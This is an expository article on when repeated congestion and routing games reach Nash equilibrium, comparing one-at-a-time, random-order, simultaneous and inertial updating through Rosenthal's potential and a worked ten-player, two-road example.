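# Convergence to Nash equilibrium in repeated congestion games when players update simultaneously or in random order

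## Routing games, Nash equilibrium and the ways players revise their routes

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic that nobody directs, such as drivers crossing a city or firms sending data over a shared network. Each player picks a route to keep their own delay low, and every road or cable slows down as it fills. Routing games are a type of congestion game, in which players choose from a common set of resources and the cost of each resource depends only on how heavily players use it. In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, a strategy can be any permitted subset of the resources, whereas in a routing game it has to be a path from an origin to a destination.

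Theorists usually predict the outcome of such a game by its Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing their own choice alone. This definition doesn't specify how players reach that state. In an early study, *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993) considered network users who keep changing their flows as the load changes, and asked whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether the users reach it. Whether they reach it depends heavily on who revises when and how far each player moves.

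### Three versions of the game

In the unsplittable game, which many papers call the atomic game, finitely many players each send one unit along a single route. Player i's total delay is Σ c_e(n_e) over the links e on their route, where n_e is the number of players on link e and c_e is that link's delay function. Rosenthal, in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, studied this game as an alternative to the usual network models, which treated traffic as a continuous fluid. An equilibrium always exists when all players send the same amount, but it may not exist when the amounts differ. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gives a four-node network in which one player sends one unit, another sends two, and no pair of routes is an equilibrium.

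The splittable game also has finitely many players, but each may split its demand over several routes, as a haulage company does with its lorries. Player i's cost is Σ x_ie · c_e(x_e), summed over all links, where x_ie is the amount i sends over link e and x_e is the total load on that link.

In the nonatomic game, each driver is too small a share of the traffic to affect the delay. The delay on route P is Σ c_e(f_e), summed over the links e of P, where f_e is the amount of traffic on link e and c_e(f_e) is the resulting delay on that link. Roughgarden works directly with these amounts, without listing individual players.

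*Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) concerns how the splittable game approaches the nonatomic one in the limit, on networks whose links run side by side. This convergence between games is different from players settling on their routes within a single game.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is the choice that minimises a player's own cost given what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium every player is playing a best response, so no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own route or traffic split. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* allows players to randomise over their options (a mixed strategy) or to pick one outright (a pure strategy). When players are of equal size and each takes a single route, an equilibrium in pure strategies always exists.

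When players can split their traffic among routes, marginal costs provide a test for equilibrium. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, writes the marginal cost to player i of using link e as c_e(x_e) + x_ie · c'_e(x_e). The first term is the delay on the link, and the second is the slowdown that a little more of i's traffic causes to the traffic i already has there. The marginal cost of a route is the sum over its links. At an equilibrium, all the routes a player uses have the same marginal cost, and no unused route has a lower one. In the nonatomic game, a tiny driver has no other traffic of their own to slow down, so the second term vanishes. The test is then that all routes in use have equal delay and no other route is faster. Traffic engineers call this state a Wardrop equilibrium.

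In *Synergistic Traffic Assignment*, Bläsius, Laupichler and colleagues (2025) distinguish "impact-aware" players, who count the delay that their own arrival adds to a road, from "impact-blind" players, who go by the delay they see now. Nash equilibrium in the usual sense assumes impact-aware players, while much of traffic engineering assumes impact-blind ones. The difference is small with many drivers, as Bläsius and colleagues point out, but on roads that slow down with use it can determine whether drivers ever stop switching routes.

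### Ten players and two roads

Suppose ten players travel between the same two places and can take either of two identical roads. The delay on each road equals its load.

In the unsplittable form, the equilibrium has five players on each road. Each has a delay of 5, and a player who switched would become the sixth on the other road and have a delay of 6. With any other division, a player on the fuller road could reduce their delay by switching; at six and four, it would fall from 6 to 5. There are 252 ways to choose which five players take the first road, so the game has 252 pure equilibria, all with the same loads. With ten players, nobody is ever indifferent between the roads, because a player who shares a road with k − 1 others compares k with 11 − k, and no whole number k makes these equal. With nine players, five and four is a Nash equilibrium, but an impact-blind driver on the fuller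 road compares 5 with 4 and would rather be on the other one. Since nine is odd, no assignment would satisfy nine such drivers.

There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which every player picks a road by tossing a fair coin. The expected load on each road is five, but each player's expected cost is 5.5, because a player shares the chosen road with an average of 4.5 of the other nine players and adds one to the load.

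In the splittable form, each player has one unit to divide, and at equilibrium each sends half a unit down each road. Both roads carry 5, every player's cost is 5, and the marginal cost is 5 + 0.5 on either road. This equilibrium is unique by Orda and colleagues' theorem for parallel links, which requires marginal cost to rise strictly in both a player's own flow and the total flow, as it does here.

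If the other nine players together send an amount a down the first road, the remaining player's best response is to send x = (11 − 2a)/4 down that road, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula falls outside that range. With a = 4.5 this gives one half, as it should. Five whole units on each road is an equilibrium for players who cannot split their unit, but not for players who can. A player with a whole unit on the first road faces a = 4, so the best response is to leave three quarters there and move one quarter to the second road, which lowers the player's cost from 5 to 4.875.

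In the nonatomic form, ten units of traffic consist of countless tiny drivers, and the equilibrium again puts five units on each road.

### Who revises, and when

All the update rules below are myopic, meaning that players react to what others have just done without forecasting what they will do next. This requires little information. In *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013), for example, a player finds a good reply using only the number of players on each link. The rules differ in their schedule of revisions, which Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, call the "revision opportunities" and treat separately from how a player chooses.

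| Rule | Who revises in one step | Movers, out of ten players |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | everyone | 10 |
| One at a time, fixed order | the next player on a list | 1 |
| One at a time, random order | one player, by lot | 1 |
| Independent random updating | each player with probability p | 0 to 10, on average 10p |

Under simultaneous (or parallel) updating, all players revise their routes in the same round, each reacting to the previous round's loads even as the other players' revisions make those loads out of date. Under one-at-a-time updating, each player sees the result of the previous move. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "clockwork" for a fixed order in which players take turns from first to last and then repeat the cycle. In its random order, the next player is drawn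 uniformly from all players at every step, so a player can move twice in a row or wait a long time. With ten players, a given player has about a 35% chance of not getting a turn in the first ten steps, and it takes about 29 steps on average before everyone has had one.

"Random" updating has two meanings in this literature. In Heinrich and colleagues' work, one randomly chosen player moves at a time, but elsewhere a random group moves together. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks*, describe a navigation service with a "random update" scheme. In each round, every user revises with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, because phones do not all receive fresh traffic data at the same moment. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resilient and Distributed Generation Control of Renewable Energies* (2016)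 uses the same rule and name for power-grid generators that cannot synchronise. Two papers reporting that random updating converges may therefore be describing different processes.

Lowering the probability that each player revises in a round brings the process closer to random-order updating, but the two still differ. If each of ten players revises with probability 0.1, one player moves per round on average, just as in random order. But nobody moves in about 35% of rounds, exactly one player moves in 39%, and two or more move in 26%. When several players move in the same round, they all react to the same loads from the previous round, as they would under simultaneous updating. At probability 0.5, only about 1% of rounds have a single mover.

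Other schedules fall between simultaneous and one-at-a-time revision. Bläsius and colleagues, for instance, consider one in which all travellers with the same origin and destination revise together while the groups take turns.

### How far each player moves

A player who revises may move fully to a best response or be more cautious. In the unsplittable game, each player uses a single route, so a cautious player can only switch less often or switch only when doing so saves more than some margin. A player who splits traffic can also shift just part of it toward a best response.

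In the earlier example, a player has a whole unit on the first road while the others send 4 units along it and 5 along the second. The full best response leaves 0.75 on the first road, and going halfway towards it leaves 0.875. A projected gradient step uses only the current marginal costs, which are 6 on the first road and 5 on the second. The player multiplies each marginal cost by a small step size, subtracts the result from the amount on that road, and then moves to the nearest feasible split. A step size of 0.1 leaves 0.95 on the first road. Harks studies another rule, based on the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation, which also uses the current marginal costs. It treats them as fixed and aims for the split that would then minimise the player's cost. Here that split puts no traffic on the first road, which goes far beyond the best response. The player moves continuously towards this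 target, recalculating it along the way.

Yang and colleagues' model uses randomised routes, but it is in effect a splittable game with one unit per player. The service recommends each route with some probability, and the model computes delays from the expected load on each road. For ten users who toss coins between two roads, this gives a cost of 5, but the true expected cost is 5.5. Results about the model therefore apply only approximately to drivers who each take one whole route.

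### What it means to converge

Last-iterate convergence, the most demanding sense in common use, requires the state itself to settle. The unsplittable game has only finitely many states, so a process that settles must reach its final state in finite time. Heinrich and colleagues therefore say that a process converges if it reaches a pure Nash equilibrium in finite time, after which it stays there. When players split their traffic, the state may instead approach the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

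Time-average convergence is much weaker. If all ten players forever took the first road on odd days and the second on even days, a pattern called a two-cycle, the average load on each road would be five, the equilibrium load, but every player would face a delay of 10 every day.

When the order of revisions is random, the usual guarantee is almost sure convergence, meaning convergence with probability one. For example, *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users* (2021) proves that drivers who switch to better routes reach a Nash equilibrium almost surely from any starting assignment. Such a theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

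*Routing into two parallel links* (Altman, 2001) analyses several adjustment schemes for users who share two links with linear costs, a setting close to the ten-player example. Its convergence results are local, so they cover only starting points near an equilibrium. Harks calls an equilibrium locally stable if a process that starts close to it stays close, and globally asymptotically stable if the process also approaches it from every starting point.

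Approximate convergence means ending up near an equilibrium, or in a state where no player can gain more than some small amount by switching routes. The size of that amount matters. If it is 1, a split of six and four already counts as an approximate equilibrium of the two-road game. Pietrabissa (2019) gives a routing algorithm that converges to a Wardrop equilibrium in the limit, and presents this as an advance on earlier discrete-time algorithms that only came near one.

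A process can also settle somewhere other than intended. Roughgarden describes a network with four players and two equilibria, one with a total cost of 4 and the other with a total cost of 10, so proving that players reach an equilibrium may reveal little about how well they fare. Harks adds a small penalty term to smooth the Frank–Wolfe rule, and the resting point then need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The two-road example does not show this, because its symmetry makes an even split the resting point with or without the penalty.

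## Proofs for players who switch routes one at a time

### Rosenthal's potential function

When players switch routes one at a time, the unsplittable game always settles at a Nash equilibrium, and the proof is short. In 1973 Rosenthal found a single function of the whole state that goes down whenever a player makes a switch that lowers that player's own delay. With n_e players on link e, this potential function is

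Φ = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)].

The potential is the sum of the delays players would face on arrival if they joined each link one at a time, ignoring anyone who comes later. Because the players are all the same size, the order of arrival doesn't change the sum.

Suppose one player switches from route P to route Q while everyone else stays put. A link on both routes keeps its load, so its part of Φ doesn't change. For each link the player leaves, the link's sum loses its last term, c_e(n_e), the player's old delay there. For each link the player joins, the sum gains a new last term, c_e(n_e + 1), the player's new delay there. The total change in Φ is therefore the player's new delay minus the old one. For example, a driver who saves three minutes lowers Φ by exactly three minutes, however the switch affects other drivers' delays.

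Total delay can rise even when a switch lowers Φ. Suppose four drivers share a road whose delay equals its load, and a fifth uses another road with a constant delay of 5.5. If the fifth driver joins the other four, that driver's delay falls to 5 and Φ falls by 0.5. But the other four now each have a delay of 5 instead of 4, so total delay rises by 3.5.

Every improving switch strictly lowers Φ, so no state can repeat, and because the game has finitely many states, the switching must stop. It can only stop where no player has an improving switch, which is a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley named this the finite improvement property, as Ackermann (2009) notes in *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games*. They also proved a converse, recounted by Takazawa (2024), that any game with such a potential can be rewritten as a congestion game.

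The process may stop at a state where no single switch lowers Φ, even though Φ is lower at a state several switches away. Players in a network like Roughgarden's, which has one low-cost equilibrium and one high-cost equilibrium, can therefore get stuck in the high-cost one.

### The two-road game from ten and zero

In the two-road game, Φ is (1 + 2 + … + a) + (1 + 2 + … + b) when a players are on the first road and b on the second. If all ten players start on the first road, Φ starts at 55.

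| Loads | Delay of the player who just moved | Φ | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | (start) | 55 | 100 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 → 1 | 46 | 82 |
| 8 and 2 | 9 → 2 | 39 | 68 |
| 7 and 3 | 8 → 3 | 34 | 58 |
| 6 and 4 | 7 → 4 | 31 | 52 |
| 5 and 5 | 6 → 5 | 30 | 50 |

The movers save 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which add up to 25, the same as the fall in Φ from 55 to 30.

In fixed order, players 1 to 5 switch on their first turns, which evens the loads, so players 6 to 10 stay put. In random order, some draws pick a player who has already switched and has no reason to move again. When nine players are on the first road and one is on the second, nine of the ten want to switch. At eight and two, only eight do, and so on. The average number of draws needed to reach equilibrium is therefore 10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + 10/7 + 10/6, or about 6.5. The fixed order always sends players 1 to 5 to the second road,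 while the random order makes all 252 equilibria equally likely.

### Which orders work

*Random Potential Games with Partial Interactions* (Gayral, 2019) shows that a sequence of turns leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game with a potential if and only if each player appears in it infinitely often. If only players 1 to 4 ever got turns in the two-road game, play would stop with six players on one road and four on the other, and the six would want to switch but never get a turn. If everyone keeps getting turns, then whenever a player wants to switch, that player or someone else eventually makes an improving switch. Each such switch lowers Φ, which can fall only finitely many times.

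A fixed cycle meets the condition, and random order meets it with probability one. Away from equilibrium, at least one of the n players wants to switch, so a fixed cycle reaches such a player within n turns, and random order does so within n turns on average. This is consistent with what Heinrich and colleagues found, that the playing sequence is essentially irrelevant to whether best responses converge in potential games.

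Ackermann also lists schedules that pick the player with the most to gain or the one who has waited longest, and play reaches a Nash equilibrium under all of them. Ackermann's random schedule, however, draws only from players who want to switch, so its running times count moves and exclude turns on which nobody moves.

The argument assumes that players switch only when it shortens their delay. Suppose nine players are split five and four across the two roads. A player on the fuller road has a delay of 5 and would still have a delay of 5 after switching. If players switch anyway in this situation, Φ stays the same and the switching can go on forever, though every state it reaches is an equilibrium.

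### How many moves it can take

Rosenthal's argument proves that the switching ends but gives little information about when. If delays are whole numbers, each improving switch lowers Φ by at least 1, and Φ can't exceed n·L·D, where L is the largest number of links on any route and D the largest delay on any link. For 1,000 drivers, routes of up to 50 links and delays of up to 600 seconds per link, the bound is thirty million moves, or 30,000 per driver. Ackermann calls this kind of bound pseudo-polynomial. It grows in proportion to the delays, which can be enormous even in a game with a short description, since a twenty-digit number takes little space to write.

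If each player uses just one road, the bound on the number of moves need not depend on the size of the delays. Each delay can be replaced by its position in a sorted list of all possible delays, one for each road and each possible load. This doesn't change anyone's choices, because a player choosing a single road only compares two delays to see which is smaller. With n players and m roads there are at most n·m positions, so the potential computed from these positions starts no higher than n²·m, and every improving switch lowers it by at least 1. The players therefore settle within n²·m moves, whatever the order. When every player may use every road and always picks the best one, n moves are enough, because a player who has moved once never wants to move again.

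The trick fails for routes made of several links. Suppose the delays in a network are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. A route over the links with delays 3 and 4 takes 7, so it is faster than a single link with a delay of 10. But the route's positions in the list add up to 3 + 4 = 7, while the single link's position is 5, so comparing positions wrongly favors the single link.

Ackermann shows that fast convergence extends exactly to games in which each player's options form the bases of a matroid. This means that the options are all the same size and a player can get from any one to any other by swapping one resource at a time, with every intermediate set also a permitted option. Single roads qualify, and so do the sets of cables that connect all of a company's offices without a redundant link. A best response in such a game breaks down into one-for-one swaps, each comparing two delays, so the sorted-list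 argument applies again. The players reach equilibrium within n²·m·r best responses, where r is the largest number of resources any player uses. The bound depends on players picking their best option and not just a better one. Ackermann describes a single player connecting k points with cables who can work through k^(k−2) designs, each with less total delay than the last, which is a hundred million designs for ten points.

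For any other structure in which no option contains another, Ackermann builds a game with an exponentially long run of best responses. The game works like a binary counter. Each bit consists of four players who each choose between one resource and a pair of resources, like a driver choosing between a direct road and a two-part detour. Whenever a bit flips from 0 to 1, it triggers the next lower bit twice. With n bits there are 4n + 1 players and at least 2ⁿ moves, so 41 players can make over a thousand moves and 121 players over a billion. The run is still exponentially long if players switch only when their delay falls by some large factor.

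In that counter, the delays for each bit are at least a million times those for the bit below. Ackermann also lets the players' resources overlap in any pattern, so the game need not correspond to any road map. The game has one very long run, which a different order of moves might avoid. Ackermann cites a stronger result for networks: from some starting states, every sequence of best responses takes exponentially many moves, regardless of the order in which players move.

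### PLS-completeness

Finding an equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete, and this applies to any method, including a central computer with full information. PLS, or polynomial local search, is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where a computer can quickly score any candidate and quickly find a better neighbouring candidate if there is one. Here a candidate is an assignment of players to routes, its score is Φ, and its neighbours are the assignments that differ by one player's switch. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast way to find equilibria would give a fast way to solve every problem in PLS. Nobody has such a method, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

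An equilibrium can be quick to compute even when best responses are slow to reach one. If all players share the same origin and destination, and delays never fall as load rises, a planner can replace each link with parallel copies that carry one player each and have delays c_e(1), c_e(2) and so on. Sending all players through this enlarged network with the least total delay minimises Φ and so gives an equilibrium, which standard flow algorithms find quickly. Yet in some of these networks, players making best responses need exponentially many moves from certain starting states.

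Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, summarise earlier proofs that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete in general. But they report fast convergence to approximate equilibria when all players have the same options and one extra user raises a link's delay by at most a fixed factor.

### Players who differ from one another

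So far the players have been interchangeable. When they differ in size, convergence can be slow even if each player picks a single road. Ackermann constructs such games with players of size 1 or n, in which best responses can continue for 2ⁿ moves although the number of players grows only as n². Best responses can never cycle in these games, but they can when players of different sizes each use several resources. Ackermann gives an example with two players and four resources.

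Players may also face different delays on the same road, for example because lorries and cars have different speed limits. In *Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions*, Milchtaich (1996) studied games in which each player picks one road and has a personal delay function that rises with the number of users. These games always have a pure equilibrium. Best responses can cycle, but from every state at least one sequence of them leads to an equilibrium.

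The cycle appears in a small example adapted from a construction in Ackermann and Röglin's *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games* (2018). Three drivers, A, B and C, each have a home road and one alternative. A's home road is X and its alternative is Y, B's are Z and X, and C's are Y and Z. Each driver ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: the home road alone, the alternative alone, the alternative shared with one other driver, and the home road shared. The drivers start with A on Y and both B and C on Z, and they take turns in the order A, B, C.

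| Turn | Why the driver moves | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | home road X is empty | X | Z | Z |
| B | shares home road Z | X | X | Z |
| C | home road Y is empty | X | X | Y |
| A | shares home road X | Y | X | Y |
| B | home road Z is empty | Y | Z | Y |
| C | shares home road Y | Y | Z | Z |

After six turns the drivers are back where they started, so if they keep moving in this order they never stop. No delay function common to all the drivers could produce this cycle, because it requires sharing to affect them differently. A avoids sharing X, while B would rather share X than share Z.

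Drivers who move in random order escape the cycle. In every state of the cycle, exactly two drivers want to move, and one of the two moves leads straight to an equilibrium. If a coin decides which of them moves, the drivers settle after two moves on average. The same reasoning covers all of Milchtaich's games. They have finitely many states, and each state has a path of best responses to equilibrium, so players drawn at random eventually follow such a path with probability one. Convergence is not guaranteed if the players move in a fixed order.

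How long the random process takes depends on how the players' options overlap. Ackermann and Röglin study games in which each player has two possible roads, and draw each road as a point and each player as a line joining their two roads. If the lines form a tree, with no closed loop, delays that are the same for all players can reproduce everyone's preferences. The game then has a potential and reaches equilibrium within 2n² moves in any order, where n is the number of roads. On a single closed loop, cycles arise only when all players have the preferences of the three drivers above, or all have the mirror image of them. In those cases, the number of drivers at home goes up or down by one with equal probability at each move, until everyone is at home or everyone is away. On a loop of n drivers, this takes on the order of n² moves on average.

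For more complicated networks of options, nobody has proved that convergence in random order is slow. Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that in some of these games the expected time is super-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of the number of players. Their evidence is a family of loops with extra roads attached, designed so that imbalances between roads can multiply as well as cancel out. They simulated versions with up to 185 sections, averaging over 400 runs for most sizes and 100 for the largest, and took the results as a clear indication of super-polynomial, perhaps even exponential, growth. The simulations cover a wide range, with about 171,000 players in the largest version, but no finite range can rule out a polynomial with a high power.

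Ackermann and Röglin cite a proof that a potential exists whenever each player's delay on a road is a personal constant times the number of users, so best responses can't cycle there, whatever order players move in. But when routes have several links, an equilibrium may not exist. Ackermann proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even for two players, so a fast general test would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

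### Moves that take time and overlap

One-at-a-time updating assumes that a player can look up the loads, work out a best response and switch before anyone else starts. Durand, Garin and Gaujal (2018), in *Efficiency of Best Response Dynamics with High Playing Rates in Potential Games*, drop this assumption. In their model, each player starts updating when a private clock rings at a random moment, and working out a best response takes time δ. A second player who starts during that time may act on loads that are out of date.

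In the two-road game with loads of six and four, suppose two players on the fuller road overlap. Each expects to cut their delay from 6 to 5, but together they change the loads to four and six, and Φ stays at 31. If three overlap, the loads become three and seven and Φ rises to 34. Overlaps can therefore undo progress, but Durand and colleagues prove that with random clocks, with probability one, there will eventually be a stretch without overlaps long enough for the players to reach an equilibrium.

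Such a stretch could take a very long time to arrive, so they also calculate the average time for games in which the potential of every state is an independent random number, using the clock rate that gives the best bound. The longer version, *Distributed best response dynamics with high playing rates in potential games*, has the tighter result. For large n, the average time lies between δ·n·log n / log log n and about 1.78 times that.

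Players spend most of that time waiting for turns. They can be sure they are at an equilibrium only once everyone has had a chance to move, which takes about n·log n turns with random draws. Gayral reports that average times in random order are of this size when moves don't overlap, whereas a fixed cycle needs only between n and about 1.78n turns on average. However, a fixed cycle requires somebody to keep the order. Overlapping moves let independent players reduce the time by a factor of log log n, which is only about 1.7 for 250 players and 2.6 for a million.

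The best amount of overlap is surprisingly high. At the rate that Durand and colleagues recommend, a move overlaps with another with probability 1 − log log n / log n, which slowly approaches 1 as n grows. In simulations with up to 250 players, the process was fastest when about 78% of moves overlapped.

These averages don't carry over directly to traffic. In a random potential game, one player's switch can take Φ from any value to any other, while in a road network a switch leaves most link loads, and so most of Φ, unchanged. Some games are also much slower than the average. Gayral describes games with n players and A options each that take on the order of n·A^(n−1) turns, whatever order the players move in. For ten players with two options, that is about 5,000 turns, compared with at most ten in fixed order on the two identical roads. The proof that overlaps do no lasting harm also requires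 the clocks to sometimes leave gaps between moves, so it doesn't apply when all players move in every round.

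## Proofs for players who all switch at once, with and without randomness

### The two-cycle

When all players revise in the same round, even the two-road game can fail to converge. Suppose six players are on the first road and four on the second. Each of the six would save 1 by switching alone, so all six switch and the loads become zero and ten. Each player now expects a delay of 1 on the empty road, so all ten switch. The whole group then changes roads every round, a two-cycle in which everyone has a delay of 10.

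Any unequal split leads to the same two-cycle, because everyone on the busier road leaves it at once. Of the 1,024 ways to assign ten players to two roads, only the 252 equilibria avoid it. The players all react to the same traffic data in the same way, and more precise data wouldn't help because the data are accurate throughout.

With two players instead of ten, the cycle alternates between both on the first road and both on the second. If only one of them switched, they would reach an equilibrium. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that when two players with many options play a random potential game, simultaneous best responses soon end in a two-cycle of this kind.

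### Why the potential argument fails

When one player moves and everyone else stays put, Rosenthal's potential Φ falls by exactly the amount that player saves. When six players move together, we can find the change in Φ by adding up their moves one at a time, although all six decided to move when the loads were six and four. The first move evens out the loads and lowers Φ by 1. The second player leaves a road with five players to become the sixth on the other, which raises Φ by 1. The remaining four moves raise it by 3, 5, 7 and 9, so Φ rises by 24 in total, from 31 to 55, its highest possible value.

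In general, if one road has d more players than the other and k of its players switch together, Φ changes by k² − k·d. Φ falls if fewer than d players switch, stays the same if exactly d do, and rises if more do.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for any network. The change in Φ is at most the sum of the changes in delay that the movers expect, plus an error term for every link whose load changes. In the example, the six movers each expect to save 1, which contributes −6, and the two roads have error terms of 15 each, so the total is again +24. Every proof that simultaneous moves converge has to keep these error terms small.

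The error terms are a problem because roads slow down with use. Bläsius and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a link's cost falls as more players use it. Each extra arrival then lowers the link's cost below what the other arrivals expected, so Φ falls by at least the total saving the players anticipate. Simultaneous best responses therefore reach an equilibrium, even if players are impact-blind.

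### Convergence with a random chance of staying put

A small amount of randomness breaks the two-cycle. Under independent random updating, each player who wants to switch does so with probability p and otherwise stays put for that round, which game theorists call inertia. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the players reach an equilibrium with probability one. The proof uses only Rosenthal's potential and the fact that the number of states is finite.

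In any state that isn't an equilibrium, let w be the number of players who want to switch. The chance that exactly one of them does is w·p·(1 − p)^(w−1), which is greater than zero. Such a move lowers Φ, so a run of single moves can't last forever, and some number K of them is always enough to reach an equilibrium. Let q be the smallest chance of a single mover over all non-equilibrium states. From any starting point, the players then have a chance of at least q^K of reaching an equilibrium within K rounds, so the probability that they haven't reached one after j blocks of K rounds is at most (1 − q^K)^j, which shrinks to zero as j grows. Once they reach an equilibrium they stay there, because nobody wants to move.

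The proof works for any p strictly between 0 and 1, because it only requires a positive probability that a single player moves alone. It fails at p = 1, where the two-cycle occurs, and at p = 0, where nobody moves.

Many games without a potential also converge under this rule. A game is weakly acyclic if from every state at least one sequence of single improving moves leads to an equilibrium. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) notes that all potential games are weakly acyclic, and so are Milchtaich's games with personal delay functions. Young proved in 2004 that best responses with inertia reach a pure equilibrium almost surely in every weakly acyclic game, even if players have different probabilities of inertia. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) uses this theorem to show the same for nearly all large games that have a pure equilibrium. *Decentralized Inertial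 Best-Response with Voluntary and Limited Communication in Random Communication Networks* (2021) also proves almost sure convergence when players have to estimate one another's choices from occasional messages.

According to *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024), weakly acyclic games are the largest class in which randomised rules of this type are guaranteed to converge. Under the paper's rule, a player who cannot gain by switching stays, and any other player picks at random from the better options and the current one. With two roads, a player who would gain by switching does so with probability one half.

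The proof greatly overestimates the time to settle. With p = 1/2 and all ten players on the first road, it relies on five single moves in a row, which have a chance of about one in 36 million. The players actually settle after about six rounds on average, because several players moving at once often produce a five-five split directly.

### How likely a player should be to switch

When six players are on one road and four on the other, play settles in the next round only if exactly one of the six moves. If each of the six moves with probability one half, this happens about 9% of the time. With probability one sixth, it happens about 40% of the time, the highest chance possible when all six use the same probability. But one sixth works poorly when all ten players are on one road, because five must then move at once, which happens only about 1% of the time. The probability of moving should therefore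 fall as the roads even out.

Under a simple rule, each player on the busier road switches with probability d/(2L), where L is that road's load and d is the difference between the two loads. On average, d/2 players then switch.

| Loads | Movers needed | Probability under the rule | Chance of settling next round, rule | Same, fixed 1/2 | Same, fixed 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 1% |
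| 9 and 1 | 4 | 4/9 | 26% | 25% | 4% |
| 8 and 2 | 3 | 3/8 | 28% | 22% | 10% |
| 7 and 3 | 2 | 2/7 | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 1/6 | 40% | 9% | 40% |

The chance of settling in each round is never much below one in four, so the rule takes at most about four rounds on average, wherever the players start. With so few players, a fixed probability of one half is only a little slower, taking about seven rounds from a split of six and four.

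With many players, a fixed probability works much worse. Suppose a share α of the players is on the busier road and each of them moves with probability p. On average, a share (1 − p)α stays. If α = 1/(2 − p), the other road then has the share α, so the two roads have swapped loads. For p = 1/2, the shares are two thirds and one third. Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues, in *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, mention the same oscillation, with loads tending towards a ratio of 2 to 1, for players who look at one of two resources at random and always move if it is less busy. With 100 players split 67 to 33, the chance of reaching 50 and 50 in the next round is roughly one in 40,000, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. The players still converge with probability 1, but for a city of drivers this would take longer than a human lifetime.

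Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, prove this for a coordination game in which players on two sides of a network try to match the opposite side. For any fixed p, the expected time to reach an equilibrium from some starting states is exponential in the number of players, and the cycle has the same share 1/(2 − p). They also prove that in games whose potential is a sum over pairs of players, the expected time is polynomial if each player's probability of moving is low enough, roughly the inverse of the number of others who can affect that player.

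The two-road game belongs to this class because a player's delay is one plus the number of others on the same road. Each of the ten players can be affected by the other nine, so the theorem guarantees convergence in polynomial time for suitable probabilities below 1/18.

In the two-road game, if each of the L players on the busier road moves with probability p, the expected change in Φ is L·p·[(L − 1)p − (d − 1)]. This is negative only if p is below (d − 1)/(L − 1). With ten players on one road and none on the other, any p below 1 works, but with six and four, p must be below one fifth. When the number of players n is large, the last step requires p to be below about 2/n.

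A fixed switching probability p small enough for the last step makes all the earlier steps slow. If 1,000 players start on the same road and each moves with probability 1/1,000, it takes about 700 rounds for half of them to switch roads. Penna and Viennot prove that n players need exponential time when p shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/3) and polynomial time when p is below about 1/n. They leave the range in between as an open question.

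### Protocols for parallel roads

In *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, Even-Dar and Mansour analyse the rule d/(2L) and its extension to m parallel links, which they call BALANCE. Each of n identical users wants to minimise the load on their link. A user on a link with load L above the average n/m stays with probability n/(L·m) and otherwise moves to a link below the average, choosing less loaded links with higher probability. Nobody leaves a link that is below the average. Every link then has the same expected load in the next round.

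With n users and m links, the expected number of rounds to equilibrium is on the order of log log n + log m, which hardly grows with the number of users. After each round only random fluctuation is left, and it is about the square root of the number of users who were due to move. If a million users start on one of two links, the difference between the links is typically about 1,000 after one round, then about 45, then 9 or 10, then 4 or 5. A few more rounds are then typically enough to reach an exact balance by chance. The log m term comes from waiting for the slowest of many links. One-at-a-time updating is much slower from a very uneven start, because it needs a number of moves proportional to n.

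The speed depends on users being well informed and willing to follow the rule. Each has to know whether their link is above the average load, and Even-Dar and Mansour assume, to simplify the analysis, that the average is a whole number. A selfish user may also prefer not to follow BALANCE. Suppose six players are on one road and four on the other. If the other five players on the busier road each move with probability one sixth, a player who stays there expects a delay of about 5.2, while one who moves expects about 5.8. Staying is better, but if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would move.

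Even-Dar and Mansour therefore look for probabilities at which each user is indifferent between staying and moving, given what the others will do. On two links this probability is (d − 1)/(2L − 2). When the loads are six and four, it equals one tenth, both options have an expected delay of 5.5, and the chance of settling in the next round is 35%. The convergence time is of the same order as for BALANCE. This probability also lowers Φ the most on average, because it is half the probability at which the expected change in Φ becomes positive. But choosing it takes more foresight than following the myopic rules, since each player has to predict how likely the others are to move.

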